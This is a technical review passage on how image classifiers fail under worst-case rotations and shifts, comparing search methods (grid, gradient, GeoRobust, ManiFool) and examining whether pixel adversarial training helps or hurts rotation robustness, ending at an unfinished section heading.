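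Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles that fooled the classifier for 50 random images from each dataset and found that they often fell in separate intervals, with correct predictions in between. A network might mislabel a picture at 6°, label it correctly at 12° and mislabel it again at 24°. Testing only the two ends of the rotation range would miss some of these failures.

*A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, an earlier and shorter version of the study by Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues, plots which transformations the grid search picked as the most harmful for MNIST digits. Most, but by no means all, were at the edge of the permitted range. The network had trained on rotated digits, and the attack also added small pixel changes, so the proportions may be different for an ordinary network.

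### Why gradient search fails

The usual way to attack a classifier is to follow the gradient, and this is possible for rotation as well. With bilinear interpolation, the pixel values x_i of the turned image vary continuously with the angle φ, so the chain rule gives the slope of the loss:

$$\frac{dL}{d\varphi} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\varphi}.$$

The search moves the angle in whichever direction raises the loss, and treats the two shifts in the same way. Engstrom and colleagues allowed 200 steps, each scaled to 1% of the permitted range, which is in principle enough to cross the whole range. Accuracy after each kind of search was:

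| | Worst of 10 random tries | Gradient search | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 73.32% | 79.84% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20.13% | 62.69% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 47.83% | 63.12% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy about as much as a single random transformation, which leaves it at 60.93% and 63.39%, respectively. The gradient search was even more misleading for an ImageNet network trained with rotation augmentation. The network's accuracy was 65.96% on clean images and 66.05% under the gradient search, which made it appear perfectly robust, but the grid search reduced it to 32.90%.

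A gradient search for the angle with the highest loss can get stuck on a lower peak. Let the loss be −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, and suppose that for some image it has a low peak of 0.5 at 8° and a high peak of 3 at −17°. A search that starts at 5° climbs to 8° and stops, because the loss falls on either side. At 8°, p is still 61%, so the network labels the image correctly, while at −17° p is only 5%. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for a few random images and found many low peaks of this kind. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks, but they had large flat areas where the gradient is too close to zero to guide the search.

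Pixel attacks have less of this problem, probably because they can move in many more directions. PGD can adjust 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so when one change stops helping, another usually still does. A search over one angle and two shifts has few ways to leave a poor local maximum. Engstrom and colleagues also suspect that the uneven loss is such an obstacle because there are so few parameters. The small number also makes a grid search feasible, whereas trying just five levels for every value in a CIFAR-10 image would take 5³⁰⁷² versions, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

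Random tries work well because the transformations that fool the classifier are common. Repeating the earlier calculation for rotations and shifts together shows that fragile images on CIFAR-10 fail, on average, at about 35% or more of the combinations. If every fragile image failed at exactly 35%, ten tries would miss only about one in 75 of them, and accuracy would be near 4%. Actual accuracy is 20.13%, so the failure rate must vary a lot between images. An image that fails at only 5% of combinations survives ten tries 60% of the time. On MNIST the average failure rate for fragile images is only about 7%, which helps to explain why nearly three quarters of the digits survive ten tries while only a quarter survive the grid.

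Even the grid may miss failures between its points. The shorter version of the study used a finer grid on MNIST, with 100 angles and every whole-pixel shift, or 4,900 versions of each digit. After this search, only 0.01% of the digits, or one in 10,000, were still classified correctly, compared with 63.78% after the gradient search. The finer grid isn't the only reason for the low score, because that version also used a different, weaker network, which scored 81.88% on random transformations against 94.23% for the later one.

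### Black corners and missing content

Engstrom and colleagues ran two controls to test whether the networks fail because of the missing corners and black triangles rather than the rotation itself.

For the first, the enlarged black canvas, they trained new networks on pictures prepared the same way. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, to 91.81% on CIFAR-10 and 73.60% on ImageNet. Worst-case accuracy over rotations fell by about half, from 24.71% to 12.44% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.98% to 23.81% on ImageNet. So missing content is not the main reason for the failures.

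However, the canvas may have introduced a new difficulty, because these networks were trained on pictures with an upright black frame and tested on pictures with a tilted one. The results for shifts alone also suggest that the frame has its own effects, since worst-case accuracy rose from 66.17% to 83.38% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 60.42% to 28.03% on ImageNet.

The other control, on CIFAR-10 only, filled the empty areas with a mirror image of the nearby content instead of black. Under the combined grid, the standard network scored 5.37% with mirror filling and 8.08% with black. The 8.08% should match the 2.80% in the main results, since the clean accuracy is the same and the test appears to be too. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so gaps of a few points between these numbers are not worth interpreting. With either filling, the network failed on more than 90% of images.

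The filling matters much more to networks that have trained on turned and shifted images, as their worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 shows:

| Filling in training | Tested with black | Tested with mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 59.87% | 40.55% |
| Mirror | 41.46% | 53.95% |
| Both, chosen at random | 56.95% | 52.60% |

Changing how the borders are filled lowers accuracy by 12 to 19 percentage points in the worst-case test, but by only about 3 under random transformations. So part of what such a network learns is how to handle one particular kind of border, and a worst-case test exposes this much more than an average does.

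The controls only partly answer the objection. They show that the collapse doesn't require missing corners or black filling, but they don't show that borders are harmless, because mirrored borders and tilted frames are also unfamiliar to a standard network. The CIFAR-10 network trained on rotated images with black corners provides better evidence. It scored 91.14% on random rotations and 76.33% on the worst ones, and unfamiliar corners can't explain this 15-point gap because its training images had black corners too. But the standard network's gap was 51 points. Most of that came from unfamiliarity with either the borders or the rotated content, and these experiments can't separate the two.

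The scattered angles also suggest that the size of the black corners isn't the only cause of the errors. The corners grow steadily between 0° and 30°, so if size alone were responsible, an image that fails at 10° should also fail at 20°, but many images don't follow this pattern. The circular mask that Edixhoven and colleagues used would be a better control for a worst-case search because it keeps the border identical at every angle.

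### The smallest transformation that changes the label

Before Engstrom and colleagues fixed a range of transformations and counted the images still classified correctly, other researchers had asked how far an image must be transformed before its label changes. Answering this requires a common unit for rotations, shifts and changes of scale. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) measures how much the image itself changes. It adds up the small pixel differences between successive images on a path from the original to the transformed version, takes the shortest such path, and divides its length by the norm of the original image.

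Adding up the steps captures movement that comparing only the first and last images would miss. Once an object has moved completely clear of its old position, moving it further doesn't increase the pixel difference between those two images.

For rotation alone the score has a simple form. Turning an image doesn't change its norm, and if nothing leaves the frame, the picture changes at the same rate at every angle. If φ* is the smallest angle that changes the label, the score is

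$$\Delta = |\varphi^*| \cdot \frac{\lVert \partial I/\partial\varphi \rVert}{\lVert I \rVert}.$$

For example, if the picture changes at three times its norm per radian and the label first changes at 30° (0.524 radians), the score is 1.57. A higher score means more invariance. But one can't convert a score back into an angle without knowing how detailed the picture is. Engstrom and colleagues prefer a fixed range of angles, partly because it is easier to interpret.

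Manitest searches outward from the unmodified image over a grid of transformations, visiting them in order of distance, and stops at the first one that changes the label. On CIFAR-10, Fawzi and Frossard compared networks with two and three convolutional layers. Adding the third layer reduced the error rate only from 25.0% to 22.7% but greatly increased the invariance score, so accuracy and invariance can improve at different rates. For images with average or lower scores, the smallest combination of rotation, shift and scaling that changed the label was hardly visible. Their grid used 9° rotation steps, which are coarse enough to skip narrow ranges of angles that fool the classifier.

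Trying every transformation on a grid becomes slow as their number grows. In *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) replaced the grid with a gradient method called ManiFool. At each step, it computes the pixel changes that would move the image closer to a rival label, keeps only the part that a small rotation, shift or rescaling could produce, and applies it. It repeats this for several rival labels and returns the successful transformation closest to the original image.

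On MNIST, with rotations and shifts, ManiFool found transformations that fooled the classifier with an average score of 1.40, taking 3.6 seconds per image. Manitest found closer ones, averaging 1.33, but took 23.9 seconds. Across the four sets of transformations compared, ManiFool's scores were 1% to 9% higher than Manitest's.

This looks much better than the gradient search on the 775-version grid, but ManiFool has an easier task. It starts from the unmodified image, can go as far as it needs to, and succeeds with any change of label, whereas the gradient search must find a bad point within fixed limits. The comparison also covers only a small network on digits, where Engstrom and colleagues saw relatively few low peaks. They argue that nobody knows how close ManiFool comes to the true minimum on harder problems. That objection seems fair for ImageNet, where Manitest was too slow to provide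 a check.

The speed let Kanbak and colleagues measure the invariance of large networks for the first time, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Within each family of networks, deeper versions were more invariant. Depth did not reliably predict invariance across families, since the 18-layer ResNet was less invariant than the 16-layer VGG network.

### Worst-case searches since 2019

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced GeoRobust, a later method that keeps the fixed range but uses no gradients. The program divides the range into thirds and tests the middle of each. For a range of ±20°, it starts with −13.3°, 0° and 13.3°. It then divides some of the pieces again, giving priority to those where the classifier came closest to an error and those that are still large and little explored.

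Using rotations of up to 20°, GeoRobust reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 74% to 58%. Grid search and random sampling also reached 58% when given enough tries, so a more sophisticated search adds little when only the angle can vary. When the adversary could also shift and rescale the image, GeoRobust and grid search reduced accuracy to 46%, slightly lower than the 49% reached by random sampling.

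Wang and colleagues then ran this combined attack on 18 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers. A standard transformer's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 41.2%, and that of another transformer, Swin, fell from 80.2% to 34.6%. The most robust model, a large version of the transformer BEiT, fell from 85.6% to 65.6%. Larger models tended to be more robust, especially within a family, but a ResNet-50 kept 54.0% accuracy with less than a third of the standard transformer's parameters.

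Nobody appears to have repeated a worst-case rotation search on an image classifier released in 2025 or 2026. The computation required is very unlikely to be the reason, since testing 31 angles on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes 1.55 million runs of the network, not much more than one pass over the training set.

The closest recent studies do not measure worst-case accuracy under rotation. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* tests the vision encoder CLIP on images at eight fixed rotations but does not report how many images CLIP classifies correctly at all eight. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) measures worst-case accuracy over a grid of shifts, but not over rotations. The shifts were up to 6 pixels along each axis, and content that left one side of the image re-entered on the other. Ordinary transformers lost 14% to 25% of their accuracy in this test,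 and versions redesigned to avoid aliasing lost 2% or less.

The closest recent work to a repeat is Theau and Ducoffe's *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026), which studied a network that finds the four corners of a runway in an aerial image. A second program uses these corners to compute the aircraft's position. Theau and Ducoffe rotated 100 images by up to 30° either way to simulate the aircraft rolling, filled the gaps by reflection, and counted a failure when the computed position was wrong by more than 1,000 metres.

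Gradient search again did no better than random tries, and it did worse when the adversary could also change the contrast. GeoRobust found the most failures at every range of angles. With rolls of up to roughly 15°, it made the system fail on 90% of images taken within about 2,600 metres of the runway. At most distances, gradient search could not reach that failure rate even with rolls of up to 45°.

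## Tests of pixel adversarial training on rotated images

Pixel adversarial training does not make image classifiers rotation invariant. In most tests it has little effect on how well they classify rotated images, and in some it makes them worse. Distinguishing no effect from some harm requires care because the training also lowers accuracy on clean, upright images, and a network that makes more mistakes on those will usually make more on rotated ones too.

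Engstrom and colleagues put networks with pixel adversarial training ("pixel-trained" networks, for short) through the same grid search as their standard ones, with rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels:

| | MNIST, standard | MNIST, pixel-trained | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, pixel-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.31% | 98.65% | 92.62% | 80.21% |
| Random turn | 95.68% | 95.27% | 75.36% | 62.85% |
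| Worst turn | 70.98% | 72.03% | 24.71% | 20.98% |
| Worst shift | 89.80% | 34.13% | 66.17% | 59.02% |
| Worst turn and shift | 26.02% | 1.20% | 2.80% | 6.02% |

On CIFAR-10, the pixel-trained network is 12.4 points less accurate than the standard one on upright images and 12.5 points less accurate when each image is rotated by a random angle. Random rotation lowers the standard network's accuracy by 17.3 points and the pixel-trained network's by 17.4, so the training has almost no effect on the size of the drop. At the worst angle, the gap between the two networks narrows to 3.7 points, partly because both have low accuracy there.

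On MNIST, pixel adversarial training makes the network much less robust to shifts but no less robust to rotation. Under shifts alone, worst-case accuracy drops from 89.80% for the standard network to 34.13% for the pixel-trained one. Under rotation alone, the pixel-trained network is a point more accurate. The shifts therefore explain why accuracy under the worst combination of rotation and shift falls from 26.02% to 1.20%.

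Engstrom and colleagues don't explain why shifts became so harmful, but the harmful ones must be fairly rare. The pixel-trained network still classifies 93.72% of digits correctly after a random shift, an error rate of 6.28%. For about 64.5% of digits, it is correct on the unmodified image but wrong at some shift. Even if these digits account for all the errors, the network misclassifies them at only about a tenth of the shifts on average.

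Pixel adversarial training gives higher accuracy than standard training on CIFAR-10 when rotations and shifts are combined (6.02% against 2.80%). This is weak evidence of a benefit, because Engstrom and colleagues report both 2.80% and 8.08% for their standard network on what seems to be the same test, and that difference is larger.

### Different searches give different answers

Engstrom and colleagues also tried their two cheaper searches on these networks, again with rotations and shifts together:

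| | MNIST, standard | MNIST, pixel-trained | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, pixel-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 79.84% | 81.23% | 62.69% | 33.24% |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 73.32% | 51.18% | 20.13% | 19.38% |
| Grid | 26.02% | 1.20% | 2.80% | 6.02% |

Grid search shows that pixel training makes the MNIST network less robust and the CIFAR-10 network more robust. Gradient search gives the opposite results, with pixel training making the MNIST network slightly more robust and nearly halving the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, gradient search misses most of the transformations that cause errors in the standard network but finds many more of them in the pixel-trained one. Perhaps pixel training smooths the loss and removes some of the low peaks where the search gets stuck, though Engstrom and colleagues did not test this.

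They had no pixel-trained ImageNet network. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, did test some, but with a gradient search. For each photograph, the search takes at most ten steps and stops as soon as the network makes a mistake. With three versions of ResNet-50, it gave these results:

| Training | Clean | After the search over angles |
|---|---|---|
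| Standard | 76.1% | 68.2% |
| Pixel adversarial | 62.4% | 51.0% |
| Pixel adversarial, faster version | 53.8% | 38.6% |

Here rotation lowers accuracy by more points for the pixel-trained networks (11.4 and 15.2) than for the standard one (7.9), even though their accuracy is lower before rotation. Among photographs that a network classified correctly before rotation, the search found an angle that caused a misclassification for 12.2% with standard training and 19.9% with pixel adversarial training.

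A second result from Hsiung and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They attacked the networks by changing the hue and saturation of each photograph, then added rotation to the attack. Adding rotation cut the standard network's accuracy from 45.8% to 33.4%, and that of the faster pixel-trained version from 23.9% to 12.7%. The standard network thus kept 73% of the accuracy it had under the color changes alone, and the pixel-trained one kept 53%.

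This is the best evidence that pixel training does harm on realistic photographs, but the size of the harm is uncertain. The test was mild. The standard ResNet-50 lost only 7.9 points, whereas the one in Engstrom and colleagues' grid search lost 31 points to the worst angle within 30°. Gradient search also exaggerates the harm if it misses more of the bad angles on standard networks than on pixel-trained ones, as it did on CIFAR-10. Testing a grid of angles on the same three networks would settle how large the harm is.

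### Random angles over the full circle

Rotations of up to 30° cover only a sixth of the circle. Kamath and colleagues rotated test images by random angles of up to 180° either way, and compared standard training with two kinds of pixel adversarial training. One is the usual method with PGD. The other, TRADES, trains a network partly to label unaltered images correctly and partly to keep its prediction steady when the pixels change. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The last column divides the accuracy on rotated images by the clean accuracy:

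| Network and images | Training | Clean | Random turn, ±180° | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.89% | 33.99% | 37% |
| | PGD | 80.08% | 33.07% | 41% |
| | TRADES | 79.35% | 32.20% | 41% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 94.44% | 35.35% | 37% |
| | PGD | 83.72% | 33.50% | 40% |
| | TRADES | 81.83% | 32.96% | 40% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | Standard | 74.93% | 20.27% | 27% |
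| | PGD | 56.27% | 19.44% | 35% |
| | TRADES | 55.55% | 19.05% | 34% |

PGD training raised VGG16's accuracy under a pixel attack with ε = 8/255 from 0.05% to 44.88%, but its accuracy on rotated images fell slightly, from 33.99% to 33.07%. Kamath and colleagues give margins of 0.54 and 0.81 points for the two rotation figures, so the difference could be noise. But the pixel-trained networks were less accurate in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points, which suggests a small real loss.

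The adversarially trained network scores 13 points lower than the standard network on upright images but only one point lower over the full circle of rotations. This is because the standard network's advantage lies mostly near upright, where it is good, and disappears at large angles, where both networks are poor.

Suppose the pixel-trained VGG16 is 12.5 points less accurate than the standard one within 30° of upright, the same difference as between the networks of Engstrom and colleagues. That range is a sixth of the circle, so it contributes 2.1 points to the overall gap. The measured gap is only 0.9 points, so the pixel-trained network would have to be about 1.4 points better than the standard one at angles beyond 30°. The two studies use different architectures and interpolation, so this rough calculation is only a guess at how the gap varies with angle.

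### Dividing by clean accuracy

Comparing raw accuracies may be unfair to pixel adversarial training, because a network that classifies fewer upright images correctly has fewer correct answers to lose when the images are rotated. The obvious correction is to divide by clean accuracy, but the meaning of the ratio depends on which accuracy is the numerator.

Because the grid includes the unrotated image, the ratio of worst-case accuracy to upright accuracy is the share of correctly classified upright images that stay correct at every angle tested. On CIFAR-10, this share is 27% (24.71/92.62) for the standard network and 26% (20.98/80.21) for the pixel-trained one, based on figures from Engstrom and colleagues. On MNIST, it is 71% with standard training and 73% with pixel training. Over this range of angles, pixel training therefore barely changes the share of correctly classified images that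 rotation can cause the network to misclassify.

The ratio of rotated to upright accuracy is harder to interpret when the rotations are random. A network can get an image wrong when it is upright and right when it is rotated, so the ratio is no longer the share of correctly classified upright images that stay correct after rotation. It can even rise because a network got worse. For example, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" has 10% accuracy at every angle, which gives it a ratio of 100%.

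The rise from 37% to 41% for VGG16 is not good evidence that pixel training helps. The ratio went up because the pixel-trained network has lower clean accuracy, and it classifies no more rotated images correctly. Lucky guesses also contribute, since a network that could not recognize rotated images at all would still be right 10% of the time. But subtracting 10 points from every accuracy still leaves a rise, from 29% to 33%.

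The ratio is more useful for checking claims that pixel training does harm. If pixel training made networks especially bad at rotation, beyond lowering their accuracy in general, the ratio should fall. On CIFAR-10 it falls slightly in one study (from 81% to 78% for random rotations within 30°, and from 27% to 26% for the worst rotation) and rises in the other. Only the ImageNet results show a clear fall.

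### The falling rate of invariance

Kamath and colleagues conclude from a lot of evidence that pixel adversarial training makes networks less robust to rotation. They trained series of networks with increasingly large pixel changes (ε): 0, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and from 0 to 0.4 of the full pixel range on MNIST. As ε rises, the networks' rotation invariance profiles (the rate of invariance plotted against the range of angles) fall.

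The pattern holds for several architectures and under TRADES. Kamath and colleagues also report it on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64×64 photographs in 200 classes. Such a steady decline is better evidence than a single comparison between two networks, because chance variation in one training run is unlikely to produce it.

How can the rate of invariance fall if accuracy on rotated images hardly changes? The two figures can differ only because of images that the network gets wrong when upright. If R is the rate of invariance and s the accuracy on rotated images, then

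$$R - s = P(\text{same wrong label twice}) - P(\text{wrong upright, right turned}).$$

Neither probability can exceed the clean error rate, so R must lie within 7 points of s for the standard VGG16. For the pixel-trained VGG16, the clean error rate is 20%, so R could be anywhere from 13% to 53%. The accuracy figures are therefore compatible with a falling rate of invariance but don't imply one.

Here is an invented breakdown of 100 test images that roughly fits the measured accuracies of the two VGG16 networks:

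| | Standard | Pixel-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 33 | 28 |
| Right upright, wrong turned | 60 | 52 |
| Wrong upright, right turned | 1 | 5 |
| Same wrong label twice | 3 | 5 |
| Two different wrong labels | 3 | 10 |
| **Clean accuracy** | 93% | 80% |
| **Accuracy on turned images** | 34% | 33% |
| **Ratio of the two** | 37% | 41% |
| **Rate of invariance** | 36% | 33% |

The ratio goes up while the rate of invariance goes down for the same two networks. In this example, much of the extra instability comes from images that the pixel-trained network misclassifies even when they are upright. When a network has low confidence in its prediction for an upright image, rotating the image may easily change that prediction.

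Kamath and colleagues describe the rate of invariance as a reasonable stand-in for accuracy on rotated images when clean accuracy is high. They chose it because all the curves then start at 100%, which makes them easier to compare. But pixel training lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it raises ResNet18's clean error rate to 44%, at which point the rate of invariance is a poor guide to accuracy.

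They also plotted accuracy directly for one series of CIFAR-10 networks and still found the trade-off. However, those curves start at different accuracies, so part of the gap between them exists before any image is rotated.

The falling curves support the narrower claim that pixel-trained networks change their labels more often when an image is rotated. This matters in itself because, for instance, a program that tracks an object through a video may need a consistent label more than a correct one. To show that rotation also makes these networks lose more correct labels, one would want the rate of invariance for only the upright images they classify correctly, which Kamath and colleagues don't report.

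### Robust features and rotation

There was good reason to hope that pixel training would help with rotation. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks rely on two kinds of features. Robust features, such as fur or pointed ears, are clear to people and survive small pixel changes. Non-robust features are faint patterns that help predict the label but look like noise to people, and an attacker can reverse them with tiny changes. If networks also fail on rotated images because they rely on these faint patterns, a network that learned only robust features should cope better with rotation.

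Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, tested this with a modified version of CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues had made each picture in it by altering a randomly chosen image until a network with pixel adversarial training gave it the label of a different image. Such a network should respond mainly to robust features, so the alterations should add robust features of the new label. Any faint patterns left from the starting image are unrelated to that label, so a network trained on these pictures can't learn to rely on them.

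Wang and Horne then used standard training to train networks on either the normal images or the rebuilt ones, and tested them at the worst of 31 rotation angles. They used ResNet-50 and two networks designed to handle rotation. G-ResNet applies rotated copies of each filter, and a spatial transformer network (STN) estimates an object's pose and adjusts the image before classifying it.

| Network | Trained on | Clean | Worst turn, ±10° | Worst turn, ±30° |
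|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Normal images | 94.84% | 80.97% | 36.77% |
| | Rebuilt images | 84.75% | 67.78% | 24.94% |
| G-ResNet | Normal images | 95.72% | 83.56% | 41.74% |
| | Rebuilt images | 85.46% | 69.22% | 26.95% |
| STN | Normal images | 94.05% | 84.07% | 41.01% |
| | Rebuilt images | 84.39% | 69.52% | 26.40% |

The rebuilt images made every network less accurate on rotated images, and lower clean accuracy was only part of the reason. Among the upright images that ResNet-50 classified correctly, the share it still classified correctly at every angle within 30° fell from 39% to 29%. For the other two designs, the share fell from 44% to 32% and from 44% to 31%. Adding random rotations of up to 30° to the training raised all the scores but didn't close the gap. ResNet-50 then scored 58.75% with normal images and 42.62% with rebuilt ones.

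This result counts against extending the hypothesis to rotation. If the faint patterns made networks fragile to rotation, removing them should have made the networks less fragile, but it made them more so. The hypothesis may still be right about pixel attacks, since Wang and Horne found that networks trained on the rebuilt images resisted those better. "Robust" in this account means robust to small pixel changes, so a feature such as a pair of pointed ears can be robust even if the network recognises it only when the ears point upwards.

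Wang and Horne also tracked a ResNet-34 through 100 rounds of ordinary training on normal images. Pixel attacks succeeded more often as clean accuracy rose from 60% to about 80%, which fits the idea that the network was starting to use non-robust features. The success rate of rotation attacks stayed between 71% and 80%. If both weaknesses came from the same features, they would probably have grown together, but Wang and Horne draw no firm conclusion from this result.

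They go further and say their experiments disprove the idea that non-robust features cause the failures under rotation. That seems a little strong. Direct pixel training barely changed the share of fragile images in Engstrom and colleagues' results, while training on rebuilt images raised it by about ten points, so some of the harm may come from the rebuilding itself. The rebuilt images contain only what one network responds to, and that network probably had trouble with rotation too.

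A set of images containing only non-robust features would be a useful control. Ilyas and colleagues built one, but Wang and Horne could not reproduce the published results for it.

### Transfer between other kinds of change

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied the wider question of when training against one kind of attack helps against another. They used 100 classes of ImageNet and five kinds of attack: three that limit pixel changes in different ways, one that alters the numbers JPEG compression uses to store an image, and one that bends the image elastically. They trained ResNet-50 networks against each kind at several strengths, then attacked every network with all 32 combinations of kind and strength.

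Robustness often failed to transfer. Training against strong elastic bending was the clearest case of harm, since it generally raised accuracy against strong bending but lowered it against all the other attacks. Pixel adversarial training with a limit on the ℓ2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) did slightly worse than ℓ∞ training against ℓ∞ attacks, but better against everything else, including bending. Results for ℓ∞ training may therefore not hold for every kind of pixel adversarial training.

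Kang and colleagues did not test rotation, and bending is only a loose substitute for it. Their strongest elastic attack can move each pixel by up to 16 places along each axis. That is enough to rotate a 224-pixel image by about 7°, but the attack searches for the most harmful bending, which will rarely be a rotation. The search uses gradients, and Kang and colleagues weren't confident that it found the worst bending. Their attacks also had to produce a specific wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label.

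They also warn that comparisons can mislead when one attack is much stronger than another. Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, addressed this by adjusting the strength of each change until it lowered a standard network's accuracy by 10 points. Their six natural changes included elastic and wave-like distortion, but again not rotation. Across five image datasets, pixel adversarial training lowered accuracy on naturally altered images.

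In the other direction, Gulshad and colleagues found that training on elastic and wave-like distortions improved accuracy under pixel attacks. This seems to contradict Kang and colleagues, but they trained only on the most harmful bending they could find, while Gulshad and colleagues trained on random distortions mixed with clean images. Gulshad and colleagues also used weak pixel attacks, which lowered a standard network's accuracy by only 10 points.

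For *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (2021), Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues built a program that lets people change a computer-generated 3D scene and watch how a network's predictions respond. Three of the five machine learning researchers who tried it noticed that an adversarially trained network seemed surprisingly sensitive to changes such as zooming or rotating.

To check this impression, Sietzen and colleagues took four 3D models, including a dog and a fire truck, and turned each about its vertical axis from −70° to 70° in seven steps, as if on a turntable. They did this from two heights and two distances. For each of these four set-ups they picked one reference view and measured how far the class scores moved away from it:

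$$f = \sum_{v} \frac{\lVert l^{*} - l^{v} \rVert_2}{s^{*}}.$$

Here l* lists the scores of the ten highest-scoring classes in the reference view, lᵛ lists the same classes' scores in view v, and s* is the standard deviation of all class scores in the reference view. If the distance between l* and lᵛ is 6 and s* is 2, view v adds 3 to the total. The total was considerably higher for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for a standard one on three of the four objects.

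This agrees with the falling rate of invariance in Kamath and colleagues' tests, but it is weak evidence about rotated pictures. Turning a dog on a turntable shows a different side of it, so some change in the scores is reasonable. The scores can also change a lot without changing the top label. The pixel training used an ℓ2 limit instead of ℓ∞, and the test included only four objects.

The black corners that rotation adds to an image may hurt adversarially trained networks more than standard ones, because adversarially trained networks may depend more on the background. In a side result, Sietzen and colleagues gave both networks photographs with misleading backgrounds. The adversarially trained network classified 12.3% correctly and the standard one 22.3%, where guessing would give 11.1%. Testing pixel-trained networks with the corners masked at every angle would show whether this matters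 for rotation, but nobody seems to have done so.

### Larger models since 2025

Almost all of this evidence comes from convolutional networks from 2022 or earlier. Researchers now often apply pixel adversarial training to large pretrained models, especially CLIP, by fine-tuning the image encoder on adversarially altered images. Nobody appears to have published rotation tests of these CLIP models, other adversarially trained vision transformers, or large ImageNet models from 2025 or 2026 trained with pixel adversarial training.

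Recent studies of robust CLIP don't test rotation. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) compares several versions on 16 image datasets, but only with clean images and PGD attacks. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) tests robustness to adversarial perturbations, also on 16 datasets. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) includes what it calls geometric attacks, but these overlay patterns of shapes on the image rather than rotating it.

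Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, found that pixel adversarial training unexpectedly improved CLIP models' judgments of image similarity, a result that might bear on rotation. They asked models which of two images was more similar to a reference image. On one set of these questions, a mid-sized CLIP model agreed with people 85.1% of the time before the training and 91.1% after it. Such training rarely improves performance on unaltered images, as it did here.

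The questions were designed to capture similarity in pose and perspective, among other things, so a model could improve on them by becoming more sensitive to how an object is turned. Croce and colleagues tested robustness only to ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes, so their tests don't show whether the features became more or less invariant to rotation.

Anyone who runs the rotation test will again have to account for clean accuracy, because adversarial training can lower it much more than it does on CIFAR-10. *Diversifying Counterattacks* reports that the original CLIP classifies 65.43% of a set of flower photographs correctly, while one adversarially trained version classifies only 27.78% correctly. With a gap that wide, the most informative figure would be the share of correctly classified upright images that each model still classifies correctly at every angle.

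## What the theorems say about having both kinds of robustness

Pixel adversarial training may fail to help with rotation because of how networks happen to learn. A more serious possibility is that the two kinds of robustness conflict, and no classifier could resist both small pixel changes and rotation. Several papers prove theorems about this for simplified data. These theorems are weaker evidence of a conflict than they appear, partly because photographs differ from the simplified data and partly because one of the bounds allows high accuracy under both pixel changes and rotation.

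### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the toy model behind two of these theorems. An "image" in this model is a list of d + 1 numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One number, x₀, is a strong feature that equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d numbers are weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean μy and standard deviation 1, where μ is tiny.

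With d = 10,000 and μ = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. If p is 0.95, averaging the weak features is more accurate than using the strong one.

An attacker who can change every number by up to 2μ, or 0.06, can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. This moves each weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.06 is too small to flip the sign of x₀, which is 1 or −1, so the classifier sign(x₀), which uses only the strong feature, is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

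A classifier could also use both kinds of feature. Let q be the probability that it sides with x₀ when x₀ and the weak features favour different labels, and suppose it gives the right answer whenever they agree on it. On clean data it goes wrong only when x₀ is misleading and it sides with x₀, so its clean accuracy is C = 1 − (1 − p)q. Under attack, the weak features always favour the wrong label, so it is right only when x₀ is correct and it sides with x₀. Its accuracy under attack is A = pq. Eliminating q gives

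$$A = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1 - C).$$

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can exceed this value. With p = 0.95 the limits are:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible accuracy under pixel attack |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% |

Gaining the last few points of clean accuracy here greatly reduces accuracy under attack, because it requires relying on features that the attacker controls. Tsipras and colleagues also show that ordinary training of a simple linear classifier gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% accuracy under attack. Pixel adversarial training of the same classifier puts all the weight on x₀, which gives accuracy p with or without an attack.

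The model does not yet include rotation. The weak features all have the same distribution, so rearranging them changes nothing. Studying rotation requires an assumption about how it affects the features, and the two papers that extend the model make opposite assumptions.

### If rotation moves the strong feature

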